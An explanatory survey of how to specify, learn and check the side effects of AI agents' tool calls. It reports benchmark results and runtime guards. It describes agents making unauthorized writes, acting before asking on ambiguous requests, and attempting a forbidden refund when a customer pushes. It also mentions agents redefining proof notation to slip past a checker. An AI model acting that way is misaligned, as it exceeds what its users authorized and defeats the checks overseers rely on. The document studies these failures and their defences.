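This is the step-by-step baseline again, with two improvements. It compares probabilities, so a share price that moves at random doesn't count as the agent's doing. The contract can specify the null action, which for the car could be "follow the road". Chen also pairs each action with a safe default, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. The contract fixes this pairing in advance, so nobody can pick a convenient comparison later.

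The definition covers only changes made in the next step. An agent that schedules a deletion for midnight changes no file now, so the contract has to designate the schedule as well. The definition also doesn't separate good changes from bad ones, since paying the right invoice is as side-effect-bearing as paying the wrong one. It identifies the actions that need permission, but somebody still has to decide which of them the user has permitted.

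### Counting the changes nobody authorized

SABench, a benchmark that appeared in October 2026, starts from that decision. Each task comes with a set of authorized writes, where a write is any call that changes something. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), the paper that presents it, defines the collateral damage of a run τ as

    CD(τ)  =  W(τ) − (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit)

W(τ) is the set of writes the agent successfully made, and A_explicit is the set the user authorized. A_implicit covers only marking an email as read when the agent also handles it in some other way. A program replays the writes to check whether the agent reached the goal, and separately checks whether the agent stayed within the authorized set.

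In one task, the user asks for a response to a client's emailed complaint about a timeout. The authorized set contains a reply to that email. Four of the eleven models tested also commented on a linked support ticket. These four reached the goal, but their comments were collateral damage.

The benchmark has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. They contain four kinds of trap: an ambiguous request, a look-alike target, a change that spreads to other people, and a related object that invites extra work. In the 45 ambiguous tasks the authorized set is empty, because the agent should ask a question first. Each model attempted each task once, for 2,211 runs:

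| | All 201 tasks | The 156 unambiguous tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 89.2% | 86.1% |
| Runs with collateral damage | 15.2% | 8.4% |
| Collateral damage among runs that reached the goal | 12.8% | 4.1% |

The last figure in the right-hand column is the better estimate of how often a finished job includes an unauthorized change. The ambiguous tasks have no goal conditions, so every run counts as reaching the goal, even if the agent guessed and emailed the wrong document. Agents made a change before asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous runs, despite instructions to ask.

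Models with similar success rates could differ widely in how often they caused collateral damage. DeepSeek V3.2 reached the goal in 87.6% of runs and caused collateral damage in 23.9%, while GPT-5.4 reached it in 88.1% and caused damage in 7.5%. Across all models, the damage rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. These models are no longer the newest, so the size of the gap is more informative than the ranking. Damage was about twice as common for targets that belonged to a series or thread, or had related records in another tool, as for targets that were isolated or only had outside recipients.

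A fixed set of authorized writes doesn't test whether an agent notices that its permissions have changed. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes tests for this, such as forbidding the usual tool for a task and providing an approved alternative.

### Listing what is forbidden or what is permitted

A short list of either forbidden or permitted changes can cover infinitely many possible changes. A list of forbidden changes allows any change that nobody thought of, while a list of permitted changes rules it out. Suppose the only limit on the disk is dont-disturb(exists(f) ∨ archived(f)). The agent could overwrite paper.tex with an empty file, which frees 5 GB and reaches the goal. The constraint holds because the file still exists, but the paper's contents are gone. The specifier could add constraints about contents, permissions and locations without ever knowing whether the list was complete.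 If the agent may only delete the cache, the specifier needs none of these constraints. A list of permitted changes is therefore the safer default when the possible changes can't all be listed.

In a further SABench experiment on 115 of the tasks, instructing GPT-5.4 to ask before any external write or any write to an unnamed target reduced collateral damage from 18.3% to 5.2% of runs, but also lowered its success rate from 95.7% to 79.1%. In the main experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro caused the least collateral damage but asked unnecessary questions most often.

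People also disagree about what a request permits. Three annotators judged 106 possible writes without seeing the benchmark's verdicts, and they reached no clear majority on 28 of them. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the benchmark 72 times and disagreed six times. In all six disagreements, the benchmark was too strict, flagging a write that the majority considered authorized.

Examples of forbidden actions have a similar weakness in training. *Small agents should know what their tools do* trained agents on calls they must not make. None of the trained versions learned to ask when the intended contact in a new task was ambiguous.

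Forbidding does have one clear advantage, which is that a user can write a dont-disturb constraint once and keep it for every task, whereas SABench needs a new authorized set for each. A permitted action can also do harm in a particular state. Permission to delete files in `work` covers the only copy of a paper stored there. The two styles therefore work best together. If C₀θ records whether Cθ was true at the start, the agent may perform action a only if

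    permitted(a)  ∧  ∀θ (C₀θ → wp(a, Cθ))

This is an ordinary precondition. If every tool enforces it, the protected conditions hold through runs of any length. The argument is the same as for the backups, and it requires only one check per tool. But if closing a ticket makes another system email the customer, and neither the tool's specification nor its log mentions the email, both lists will miss it.

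## Obtaining the specification: by hand, from traces or from a language model

So far, each tool has come with a specification. In practice somebody has to produce it, usually for a tool that somebody else built, and a mistake in it carries over into every proof. The main sources differ in what they cost and how they go wrong:

| Source | Main cost | Accuracy | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
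| A person writes the specification | Months or years of expert work | High within its scope, after testing | Leaving out whole topics to keep the work manageable |
| A program learns it from recorded calls | Collecting records that are varied enough | Exact for simple actions, under strong assumptions | Misjudging a condition that never varied in the records |
| A language model writes it from documents | Low, apart from review | Uneven | Copying a gap or ambiguity from the document |
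| A language model predicts results without a specification | Training on millions of interactions | Right most of the time, one step ahead | Predicting something plausible but false |

### Writing it by hand

Ridge, Sheets and colleagues spent about two years developing *SibylFS* (2015), a formal specification of the calls that programs use to create, link, rename, read and delete files. The POSIX standard for these calls has no single reference implementation to copy, according to MIT's course notes on the paper (*SibylFS*). The specification therefore has four versions, one for POSIX and one each for Linux, OS X and FreeBSD.

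Each version defines which replies and new states may follow a call, so a program can check a recorded run against it. In one test, a script tries to rename an empty directory to the name of a non-empty one. The specification allows two error codes here, "already exists" and "not empty". A remote file system returned a third, "operation not permitted", so the checker reported a discrepancy.

Some calls allow a wider range of results. A read may return fewer bytes than the program requested, and a directory listing may come in any order. The checker therefore has to track every state consistent with the replies so far. Ridge and colleagues designed the specification to make this fast, and a four-core machine checks 20,000 runs in about a minute. An earlier project on network protocols needed 2,500 hours of processor time to check about 1,000 runs.

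Researchers tested a file system specification by running 21,070 test scripts on more than 40 system configurations. When a test revealed behavior that the specification lacked, they added it and tested again. They also found faults in the file systems, including a storage leak in one and an endless loop in another. The scripts exercise 98% of the specification but may cover a smaller share of what file systems do.

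Tests of this kind also cannot detect a specification that allows too much, only one that forbids something real systems do. A specification that allowed every reply and every new state would pass all 21,070 tests, but nobody could prove anything useful from it.

Ridge and colleagues proved, for an earlier version of their specification, that a call that returns an error leaves the file system's state unchanged. Someone specifying an agent's actions often has to assume this. The specification leaves out computer crashes, physical disk errors and free space, so an agent could use it to prove that paper.tex still exists after the agent deletes the cache, but not that disk usage falls below 90 GB. Adapting the specification to a file system that behaves very differently can take substantial work. According to MIT, the code has seen no significant development since the paper came out.

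Many agents act through the Unix shell, which rewrites a command before running it. Suppose a variable x holds the file name `my paper.tex`. The command `rm "$x"` deletes that file. Without the quotation marks, the shell splits the name at the space, so `rm $x` tries to delete `my` and `paper.tex` instead, and any file named `paper.tex` would be lost. *Executable Formal Semantics for the POSIX Shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2020) mentions a script for the game service Steam that wiped users' hard drives because of a misunderstanding about such rewriting.

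Greenberg and Blatt's specification, Smoosh, is itself a working shell. Its core is two functions, totalling 1,034 lines of code, that define how a command is rewritten and run, one small step at a time. They compared Smoosh with seven other shells on three sets of tests. Smoosh followed the standard most closely, and they found bugs in four of the shells, in the standard and in the standard's own tests.

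Where the standard leaves behavior open, SibylFS allows a range of behavior, but Smoosh generally picks one reading. A proof based on Smoosh may therefore fail for another shell that also follows the standard. The relevant parts of the standard use the word "unspecified" 70 times and "undefined" 17 times. Smoosh also specifies only the shell, not the programs it starts. It can determine which names `rm` receives, but describing what `rm` does with them requires another specification.

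Others can build on an existing specification. *Sharpen the Spec, Cut the Code* (2025) describes a file system that language-model agents coded from a detailed, 45-module specification. Some of the specification's preconditions and postconditions came from an earlier, formally verified file system. The developers traced most problems to the specification, so they could correct it and have the agents regenerate the code. Someone who specifies an outside service can't change its code, so they have to make the specification fit the code.

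### Learning from three calls

Records of past calls can replace some of this work. Suppose a log shows three facts about a file before and after each call to delete it:

| Call | Before | Reply | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete(a) | Exists, archived, not locked | ok | Doesn't exist, archived, not locked |
| delete(b) | Exists, not archived, not locked | ok | Doesn't exist, not archived, not locked |
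| delete(c) | Exists, archived, locked | error | No change |

We assume that the real precondition joins some of these facts or their negations with "and", and that the tool works the same way on every file. The six candidates are exists, archived, locked, and the negation of each.

A successful call rules out every candidate precondition that was false before it. The first call leaves exists, archived and ¬locked. The second rules out archived, because the tool deleted a file with no archive copy. A failed call shows that at least one real precondition was false. The third call failed, and of the two remaining candidates only ¬locked was false before it, so the tool must require ¬locked.

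The same records narrow down the effects of deletion. After both successful calls, the file no longer existed. Deletion doesn't add an archive copy, since b had none afterwards, and it doesn't remove one, since a kept its copy. The log can't show whether deletion also unlocks a file, because both deleted files were already unlocked. That doesn't matter, since the tool never deletes a locked file.

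Two versions of the precondition are left:

    exists(f) ∧ ¬locked(f)
    ¬locked(f)

They differ only in what they predict for a call on a file that doesn't exist, and the log contains no such call. In general, if P was true before every recorded call, "requires P and R" and "requires R" predict the same replies to those calls. More records in which P is true won't distinguish the two, and neither will a better learning algorithm.

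A cautious learner keeps every candidate precondition that the data haven't ruled out. Suppose office staff always archive a file before they delete it. Their log contains no deletion of an unarchived file, so the learner lists archived(f) as a precondition. This does no harm if the agent uses the list only to decide when it may call the delete tool. But somebody could also take the list to mean that the tool blocks the deletion of unarchived files, and the agent might then rely on a check that doesn't exist.

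Logs from careful users are poor evidence about preconditions because they rarely break them. To find out whether a suspected precondition is real, someone has to break it on purpose, for instance by deleting a disposable file that has no copy.

### Rules for any object

The example assumed that one rule covers a, b, c and every other file. Researchers call such rules lifted action models. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2026) studies how little information a log can contain and still allow a program to learn a correct model from it.

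Their starting point is SIFT, an algorithm that can learn a STRIPS model, including its fluents, from successful calls alone, without any readings of the state. For example, if a robot's log contains calls move(x, y), from cell x to cell y, SIFT can test the hypothesis that each call makes some fluent false for x and true for y. It assumes that no action makes a fact true when it is already true, or false when it is already false. For each cell, the calls must then alternate between making the fluent true and false. If the log contained move(A, B) followed directly by move(A, C), the fluent would become false for A twice in a row, and SIFT would reject the hypothesis. If the log doesn't contradict the hypothesis, SIFT has in effect found the fluent "the robot is at this cell". Testing one hypothesis takes time proportional to the length of the log.

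The method depends on calls that name everything they affect, and real calls are often shorter. Gösgens and colleagues extend it to several kinds of log, which they illustrate with a robot that delivers packages:

| Calls in the log | What the log must show about the state |
|---|---|
| move(from, to), pick(package, cell), drop(package, cell) | Nothing |
| move(to), pick(package), drop() | Nothing |
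| right(), up() and so on, pick(package), drop() | The robot's position and which cells are next to each other |
| right(), up() and so on, pick(), drop() | The same, and any package in the robot's own cell |

In the second row, the program first determines where the robot is and then uses that location to fill in the missing arguments. In the last two rows, the calls contain so little information that the log has to include readings of the state. The last row also requires that no cell hold more than one package.

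A software agent's tools often resemble the lower rows of the table. The call delete(cache) doesn't identify the data that the file name refers to, so learning about hard links would require readings that show which names share data. SIFT can invent fluents, but it can't discover an event that leaves no pattern in the log, such as a colleague forwarding a draft.

Gösgens and colleagues prove that their methods find a model equivalent to the real one if the log is rich enough. They assume that the readings contain no errors and that the actions follow a slightly extended form of STRIPS. You can't tell from the log alone whether it is rich enough, as the three deletions showed.

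### Learning from documents and traces together

Tools usually come with names, descriptions and lists of inputs, which a language model can read along with any records. *Contract2Tool*, by Babu and Iyer, tests how much each kind of evidence helps. A language model reads the evidence about a tool and lists the facts the tool requires, the facts it produces and a risk level. A program then maps the model's wording to a fixed vocabulary and rejects invalid entries.

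Babu and Iyer tried this on 100 invented tools for calendars, email and files, and compared the results with the correct answers. The F1 score in the table is 1 if the model lists every correct fact and no others, and it falls with each omission or extra entry:

| Evidence | Preconditions (F1) | Effects (F1) | Whole contract correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0.77 | 0.86 | 43% |
| Description and list of inputs and outputs | 0.99 | 0.80 | 54% |
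| The same, with documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 51% |
| Documentation and traces (Claude Opus 4.8 only) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 77% |

The first three rows are averages over several models. Preconditions were easy to find, probably because many, such as "has an event identifier", can be read from the list of inputs. Effects were harder to find. Several models inferred that a calendar search produces a list of events, but the next tool needed the identifier of one event. A record of the state before and after the search shows that an identifier has become available.

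The contracts were meant for a filter that shows an agent only the tool it needs next. Babu and Iyer tested the filter on 283 steps. With contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from documentation, it showed the right tool in 84.1% of steps. With contracts from traces, or from documentation and traces together, it did so in every step. On 102 complete tasks, agents succeeded 98% of the time with the learned contracts, 99% with the correct ones, and 77.5% when they saw all 100 tools.

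These results are probably optimistic for real services. The traces came mainly from correct solutions to the benchmark's tasks, and the filter test also follows such solutions. Nearly all the recorded calls succeeded, so the traces provide little evidence about preconditions. Unlike an effect specification, the contracts list what a tool produces but have no separate place for what it makes false or leaves unchanged. They can therefore help an agent find the next tool but can't prove that paper.tex survives. Babu and Iyer recommend human review for tools that send, delete or share things.

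### Two readings of one manual

When there are no correct answers to compare with, one can have a language model formalize the same document twice and look for disagreements between the two versions. MANTRA, by Anand and colleagues, does this to generate tests of whether agents follow a manual.

For each test, GPT-5.4 writes a scenario and a set of checks on the agent's calls. Separately, it writes a model of the tools, with preconditions and effects, from the same part of the manual. A solver then searches for sequences of calls that the two treat differently. In simplified form, it looks for solutions to two kinds of formula:

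    Checks ∧ Effects ∧ ¬Preconditions
    Model ∧ (all checks except c) ∧ ¬c

A solution to the first is a run that passes every check but breaks a precondition in the model. Suppose the manual allows a purchase order only for items that are out of stock, and the scenario concerns a monitor that is in stock. The checks require the agent to look up the inventory and assign a warehouse worker, but they don't forbid a purchase order. The solver can therefore find a run in which the agent does both and also orders a monitor. Such a run shows that either the checks are too weak or the model is too strict. Here the checks are too weak, and the fix is to add one that forbids the order.

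A solution to the second is a run that the model allows and that fails only check c. For example, if c requires the agent to set delivery options but the manual doesn't, the solver will find a run without this step, and the check is probably too strict.

A language model chooses whether to repair the model of the tools or the checks for individual scenarios. It first looks for a single mistake in the model of the tools that could explain several disagreements, and then turns to the checks. It chooses from a fixed set of edits, which a program carries out, so a repair can't produce a malformed formula. The solver then searches again. After at most five rounds, unresolved cases go to a person.

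Anand and colleagues started with 703 test cases in six domains, including airline bookings, retail and cabin safety. Only 297 passed the automatic process, so most of the language model's first attempts failed to reach agreement within five rounds. The researchers then removed 12 cases with technical faults, leaving 285. The share that survived was 59% for a retail manual of 1,158 words and 26% for the cabin-safety manual, which has 16,644 words and comes with 148 tools.

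Agreement is strong evidence only if the two readings tend to have different errors. Suppose each has a 10% chance of getting a rule wrong. Both will be wrong 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they always have the same error, and the solver will then find no disagreement. Shared errors are possible here because the same language model writes both readings from the same text. For example, if a manual requires approval for "orders over €500", both readings might apply the limit to each item when the company means the order total.

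The repairs can also create false agreement. If the model of the tools is wrong and the checks are right, a bad decision by the judge changes the checks to match the model. And if the manual is wrong about a tool, the model and the checks will both contain the error even when they follow the manual perfectly.

Anand and colleagues inspected every case that passed and found none in which both sides contained the same invented detail. This is reassuring about how GPT-5.4 read these manuals, but it doesn't test whether the manuals describe the tools correctly. Anand and colleagues don't present their method as a certification.

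### Predicting without a specification

A language model can also predict what the environment will return directly, without a specification. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, presents two models trained for this. They take the history of an interaction and the agent's next action, and generate the text the environment would return, such as a terminal's output or the contents of the next screen. The training data came from more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven kinds of environment.

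Such a model may predict effects that nobody would think to specify. In one task, an agent had to configure the mail program Postfix to pass certain messages to a mailing list. Without the training, the agent predicted that changing the routing would be enough. After similar training, it correctly predicted that Postfix would reject an unknown recipient before checking the routing, and it fixed the right setting.

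To measure this, the Qwen Team looked at an agent with 35 billion parameters on a set of terminal tasks. They took only the turns in which the agent's reasoning contained an explicit prediction and compared that prediction with the real response. The share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% before the training to 78.3% after it. The agent may have made predictions on different turns before and after, so the improvement is only approximate.

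An agent that plans ahead needs several correct predictions in a row. If each is correct with probability 0.783, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row are all correct is

    0.783¹⁰ ≈ 0.087

or about 9%. With 0.699 it is about 3%. To be right about ten steps 90% of the time, the agent would need to be right about each step 99% of the time.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is a simplification. If all the errors fell in a few difficult tasks, far more than 9% of ten-step predictions could be correct. An early error can also make later ones more likely, because each prediction builds on the last. The calculation doesn't apply to an agent that observes the real response after every action, since it can correct its estimate of the state. It matters most when an agent has to predict the result of a sequence of irreversible actions before taking them.

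A model can also predict the response correctly without predicting how the state changes. When `rm cache` succeeds, the terminal normally prints nothing, whether the command frees 6 GB or, because of a second hard link, frees no space. An effect specification describes the state itself, including parts that don't appear in the response.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* also reports a broader test of 2,170 predictions, in which another language model graded each predicted response against the real one. The larger Qwen model had the best average, 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. Simulated web searches were hardest, with a best score of 37.8. Results of things like calculations had to be exact, but the contents of files that existed before the interaction began only had to be plausible. That standard is sensible for a simulator used in training, but an agent about to delete a file needs to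 know what that file contains. The Qwen Team also found that training in simulated environments worked well only if the simulator received a sufficiently detailed description of the initial state.

Finally, a predictor usually gives one likely response, but a proof has to cover every possible outcome. Even 100 sampled predictions may not include the harmful outcome.

### Modeling only the relevant actions

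A model doesn't have to predict the effect of every action in every state. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) limit it to affordances, which are pairs of a state and an action where the action achieves its intended result. For example, "pick up the block" is an affordance when a robot's hand is next to the block, but not when the hand is across the room, because it would close on nothing.

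More precisely, let P_I(τ | s, o) be the intended probability of a course of events τ when the robot performs action o in state s, and let P_true be the real probability. The pair (s, o) is an affordance if

    d(P_I(τ | s, o), P_true(τ | s, o)) ≤ ζ

where d measures the distance between the two distributions and ζ is the largest acceptable error. An affordance is therefore like a precondition combined with an effect, except that the effect only has to be approximately right.

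The gain comes from searching fewer plans. If 20 actions are possible at each step but only four are affordances, the number of five-step plans falls from 20⁵ = 3.2 million to 4⁵ = 1,024. In experiments with a simulated robot arm and blocks, Khetarpal and colleagues used language models both to select the affordances and to predict results. This left fewer options at each step and led to higher rewards than predicting the results of all actions. They also prove that an agent able to carry out a wide enough range of instructions must already contain a partial model of this kind.

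Selecting the wrong actions can make the search fail, though. In one test, the robot had to stack three blocks and could use a perfect simulator to predict results. The search still failed badly when the list of affordances was wrong, because the actions the robot needed were never simulated.

When a specification is used for safety, irrelevance to the goal isn't enough reason to leave out an action, because that action could destroy a file. A partial specification can still support a safety proof, but only if the agent is unable to perform any action in a state that the specification doesn't cover.

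### When the agent already has the rules

An agent can have a correct description of its actions and still break the rules for using them. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* with 50 planning tasks, 10 of which had no solution. Each task had a formal model in the planning language PDDL, which GPT-5 translated into plain English. The researchers checked the translations by hand. The agents could read what every action requires and does, for example that a server must have free capacity before it takes on more work. They never saw the formal model, which a program used to check every action.

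The researchers ran four language models with various prompting methods, for 1,800 runs in all. In one setting, the model wrote out a complete plan. In the other, it acted step by step and could look at the current state whenever it wanted. An action with a false precondition ended the run:

| | Complete plan in advance | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Best success rate on the 40 solvable tasks | 77.5% | 40% |
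| Share of failures caused by a false precondition | 89% | 84% |
| Unsolvable tasks recognized, all runs | 9% | 8% |

Acting step by step should have been no harder, because an agent could have retrieved the description, written the whole plan and then carried it out within the limit on calls. But agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. Adding a second copy of the model as a critic didn't help, perhaps because the critic had the same history and couldn't check the state.

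The tested models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each, and each configuration attempted each task only once. All of these models are much older than the leading models of late 2026, and none was trained for long reasoning, so current success rates are probably much higher. The test's design will stay useful longer than its results, because it separates not knowing a rule from not applying it. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues conclude that the language model shouldn't decide whether to check an action, and that a reliable validator should stop invalid actions before they run.

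## Checking a call before its effects become final

A validator can use an effect specification in three ways. It can test a call's precondition and then check the reply, require a proof that every possible outcome is acceptable, or run the action in a reversible environment and check what changed.

### Testing the facts behind a call

Suppose a coding agent proposes to run a script with the line `from dvc import DVC`. The method in *StateMirror* parses the script without running it and extracts two conditions: that a module named dvc is available, and that the module provides something named DVC. These conditions come from the call itself, so nobody has to write a contract for it. Read-only checks of the workspace find the module but not the name, so the agent gets a warning that the second condition is false.

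On the benchmark of 2,508 calls, the method did better than language models that judged the same calls:

| Method | Warnings that were right | Mistaken calls caught | Median time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| *StateMirror* | 94% | 72% | 1.5 milliseconds |
| Kimi K3 as a judge | 77% | 45% | 16.8 seconds |
| Qwen3.7 Plus as a judge | 69% | 53% | 17.7 seconds |
| Extract the conditions and assume they are false | 58% | 98% | 0.75 milliseconds |

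Since 56% of the benchmark's calls were mistaken, a method that warned about every call would be right 56% of the time. Extracting conditions without checking them (last row) is hardly more accurate, so nearly all the benefit comes from checking the conditions against the workspace.

Mistaken calls are much rarer in ordinary use, which usually means that a larger share of warnings are false alarms. But in a live trial on 385 tasks, the method warned about 50 of the 3,829 calls it checked, and 46 of those 50 failed as soon as they ran.

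In another trial, the researchers took 79 runs that contained a mistaken call, replayed each one up to that call, and then let the agent continue with blocking switched on. The average time per run fell from 739 to 623 seconds, and the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) fell by 12%. The agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks both with and without blocking. These 79 runs came from a set of 475, so the average saving over all runs would be much smaller.

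If a check can't determine whether a condition is true, the method lets the call through. This is a sensible default when a mistake wastes a few steps, but not when the unknown condition is whether a file has a backup. The method also tests only whether a call can run as intended. For example, `rm paper.tex` passes because paper.tex exists.

### Checking the reply

The contracts in *ToolGate*, introduced earlier, add a check after the call. The system ranks the available tools by relevance, removes those whose precondition P is false in its trusted record S, and chooses among the rest. When the chosen tool returns a result r, the system tests the postcondition Q:

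    accept  =  Q(S, r) ∧ r is well formed
    S′      =  update(S, r)   if the system accepts r
               S              otherwise

Rejected results also stay out of the model's later reasoning. To measure what each check contributes, the researchers removed them in turn. These are the average success rates on three groups of tasks from the benchmark MCP-Universe, with GPT-5.2 as the model:

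| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Both checks | 57.0% |
| Postcondition check only | 52.5% |
| Precondition check only | 46.2% |
| Neither check | 37.6% |
| ToolChain*, the best of five other methods | 51.5% |

The precondition check rejected 17.6% of all calls on this benchmark and the postcondition check rejected 11.8%, for a total of 29.4%. Removing the postcondition check nevertheless hurt performance more. One possible reason is that a call with a false precondition often fails visibly even without the check, whereas an empty or irrelevant result can mislead the agent for many steps.

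The system's lead over ToolChain* is modest. On another benchmark, ToolBench, GPT-5.2's completion rate was 2.5 to 3.3 percentage points higher with the system than with ToolChain*. On the MCP-Universe tasks about managing code repositories, the system scored 45.45% and ToolChain* scored 39.39%. Both figures are multiples of 1/33, which suggests a difference of two tasks out of 33. The system also reduced the average number of calls per task on ToolBench from 6.78 to 4.21.

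Discarding a bad result is safe if the tool only looks something up. But suppose a payment tool charges the customer and returns a garbled receipt. The receipt fails the postcondition, so the record still lists the invoice as unpaid. If the precondition for paying is that the invoice is unpaid, the system will allow a second payment. When a check fails for a tool that changes something, the system should therefore mark the affected facts as unknown instead of keeping their old values.

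### Rules about the order of calls

Some rules concern a whole sequence of calls. A shop's agent, for example, may have to identify a customer before it looks up an order. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a system with a small language for such rules. In simplified form, this one is

    before    get_order_details(o)
    require   an earlier call find_user_id_by_email(e)
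              whose output is the owner of order o

The rule refers to the earlier call's output and to the shop's database, so identifying yourself doesn't let you see somebody else's order. Agent-C looks up the order's owner through a function that the tool's developer provides.

Let τ be the list of calls and replies so far, c the proposed call and Ψ the rules. Agent-C translates all three into first-order logic and uses a solver to check whether any complete run that begins with τ and then c satisfies Ψ. It allows the call if such a run exists and refuses it otherwise. Under the rule "the agent must close every file it opens", the agent may therefore open a file, because it can close the file later. Agent-C can't force the agent to make a required call, so if the agent tries to finish with a file still open, Agent-C ends the run with an error status.

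If the solver can't find an answer within two minutes, Agent-C discards the call. *StateMirror*, by contrast, allows a call when its check is inconclusive.

When Agent-C refuses a call, it can only prompt a closed model again, but with an open-weight model it can go back to the start of the faulty call and generate a different one from there. On retail tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, this raised the success rate from 36.5% to 42.1%.

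Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The shop tasks include 115 ordinary requests and 17 in which the customer tries to make the agent break a rule:

| Model and safeguard | Obeyed the rules | Obeyed the rules and completed the task | Did the forbidden thing in the 17 hostile tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no safeguard | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
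| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard (a second model judges) | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec (rules with triggers that restrict tool use) | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no safeguard | 93.0% | 76.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 0% |

In one hostile task, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send it there, although its instructions forbade this. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

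Perfect obedience is expected from a system that refuses every call that breaks the rules, so the more informative result is that the agents still finished their work. The third column somewhat exaggerates this benefit, because a run without a safeguard counts as a failure if it completes the task by breaking a rule. On the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec did better than Agent-C, reaching 38.7% compared with 35.8%. Ordinary tasks with this model took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without a safeguard.

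Kamath and colleagues prove that if the calls so far comply with the rules, the sequence still complies after any further call that Agent-C allows. They assume that no other process changes the tools' data. The theorem covers the calls, their arguments and their order, but not what the calls do. If a booking tool adds an unexpected fee, the calls can obey every rule and still exceed the customer's budget.

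Methods of this general kind are also entering commercial use. AWS Greenlight (December 2026), from Amazon's cloud business, applies automated reasoning to tool calls.

### Requiring a proof

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, the agent has to prove that each call is safe before the call can run. The parties first agree on a condition that must always be true, such as a spending limit. The agent then sends each call with its proof to a program called the Airlock, which holds the credentials and is the agent's only way to act. The Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct. A small program can check a proof mechanically, even when the proof is hard to find.

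The statement to prove comes from the tool's transition relation D(i, s, s′), where i is the input. In this framework, s′ ranges over every state that can occur during the call, including intermediate states and changes that others make in the meantime. A call with input i is safe in state s if

    safe(i, s)  =  ∃s′ D(i, s, s′)  ∧  ∀s′ (D(i, s, s′) → C(s′))

This condition is the weakest precondition of the call for C, except that it covers the whole call, not only its end, and doesn't guarantee that the call finishes. The first half of the condition excludes the empty model, in which a call has no outcomes and so appears harmless.

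The agent usually sees only part of the state. Write View(s) for the part it can see in state s, and v for what it sees now. The call must be safe in every state that looks like this and satisfies C:

    Obl(i, v)  =  ∀s ((View(s) = v ∧ C(s)) → safe(i, s))

where s ranges over the states in which the contract is in force. This formula is the agent's obligation.

The Airlock writes the obligation itself, because an agent that supplied it might redefine the notation so that the formula meant "true", and then prove that. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* cites a case in which agents exploited notation changes in this way in a system for submitting proofs.

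### One booking

Suppose an agent is arranging a trip with a limit of €2,000. It has already committed €900 and now wants to book a hotel for at most €1,000, including fees. Let b(s) be the total committed so far, so that C is b(s) ≤ 2000. The booking tool records the maximum charge in a ledger before it contacts the payment provider. At any moment during the call, the ledger therefore either is unchanged or has one new entry:

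    D(1000, s, s′)  =  b(s′) = b(s)  ∨  b(s′) = b(s) + 1000

The proof has three steps:

1. The agent can see the total, so b(s) = 900 in every state it can't rule out, whatever else is hidden from it.
2. The relation allows at least one state, the one in which the ledger is unchanged.
3. Every state it allows has b(s′) = 900 or b(s′) = 1900, and neither exceeds 2,000.

The Airlock can therefore run the call. The proof doesn't depend on the final bill, as long as the provider refuses any charge above €1,000. If the hotel charges €940, the ledger still counts €1,000, because entries never go down. The agent then has €100 left to commit instead of €160, but the Airlock doesn't have to predict the bill.

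Small changes would make the obligation false. If the €1,000 excluded fees of up to €150, the total could reach €2,050. It could also reach €2,050 if the agent knew only that the committed total was between €900 and €1,050, because the proof would have to cover €1,050. The booking might still be harmless, but the agent would have to look up the exact committed total before it could prove this.

Time matters too, because the total may change while the agent prepares its proof. The Airlock regularly runs a control step, which reads the state again and can end the contract if the limit is in danger. The agent chooses a number n, and its proof must cover up to n control steps between the view and the call. Suppose a metered service can add €20 to the total during each control step but nothing during the booking itself. With n = 5, the worst case is

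    900 + 5 × 20 + 1000  =  2000

which is just acceptable. With n = 6 it is €2,020, and no proof exists. A larger n gives the agent more time to find a proof, but it makes the statement harder to satisfy.

A fixed rule would be simpler to enforce. For a three-night trip, the Airlock could allow at most €600 per night, which keeps the total to €1,800. But it would then reject a first night at €900, even if the next two cost €500 each and the trip came to €1,900. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* proves that no safe rule using the same view and the same models of the tools can allow a call whose obligation is false. The least restrictive safe rule is therefore to require only that the obligation be true.

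### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem of *Proof-Carrying Contracts* states that C is true at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. It has four assumptions:

- **Sound checking.** The proof checker accepts only proofs of true statements.
- **Coverage.** Each transition relation includes every state that the real call can reach from a state in which the relation allows the call.
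- **Control.** The control step starts the contract only in a state that satisfies C, and from then on it preserves C.
- **Execution.** The Airlock runs one operation at a time, reads the state after each, and runs exactly the call whose proof it checked, once and within the allowed number of control steps.

The argument is a proof by invariant. The contract starts in a state that satisfies C, and control steps preserve C by the third assumption. For a call, the accepted proof shows that C is true in every state the relation allows, and by coverage these include all the states that actually occur.

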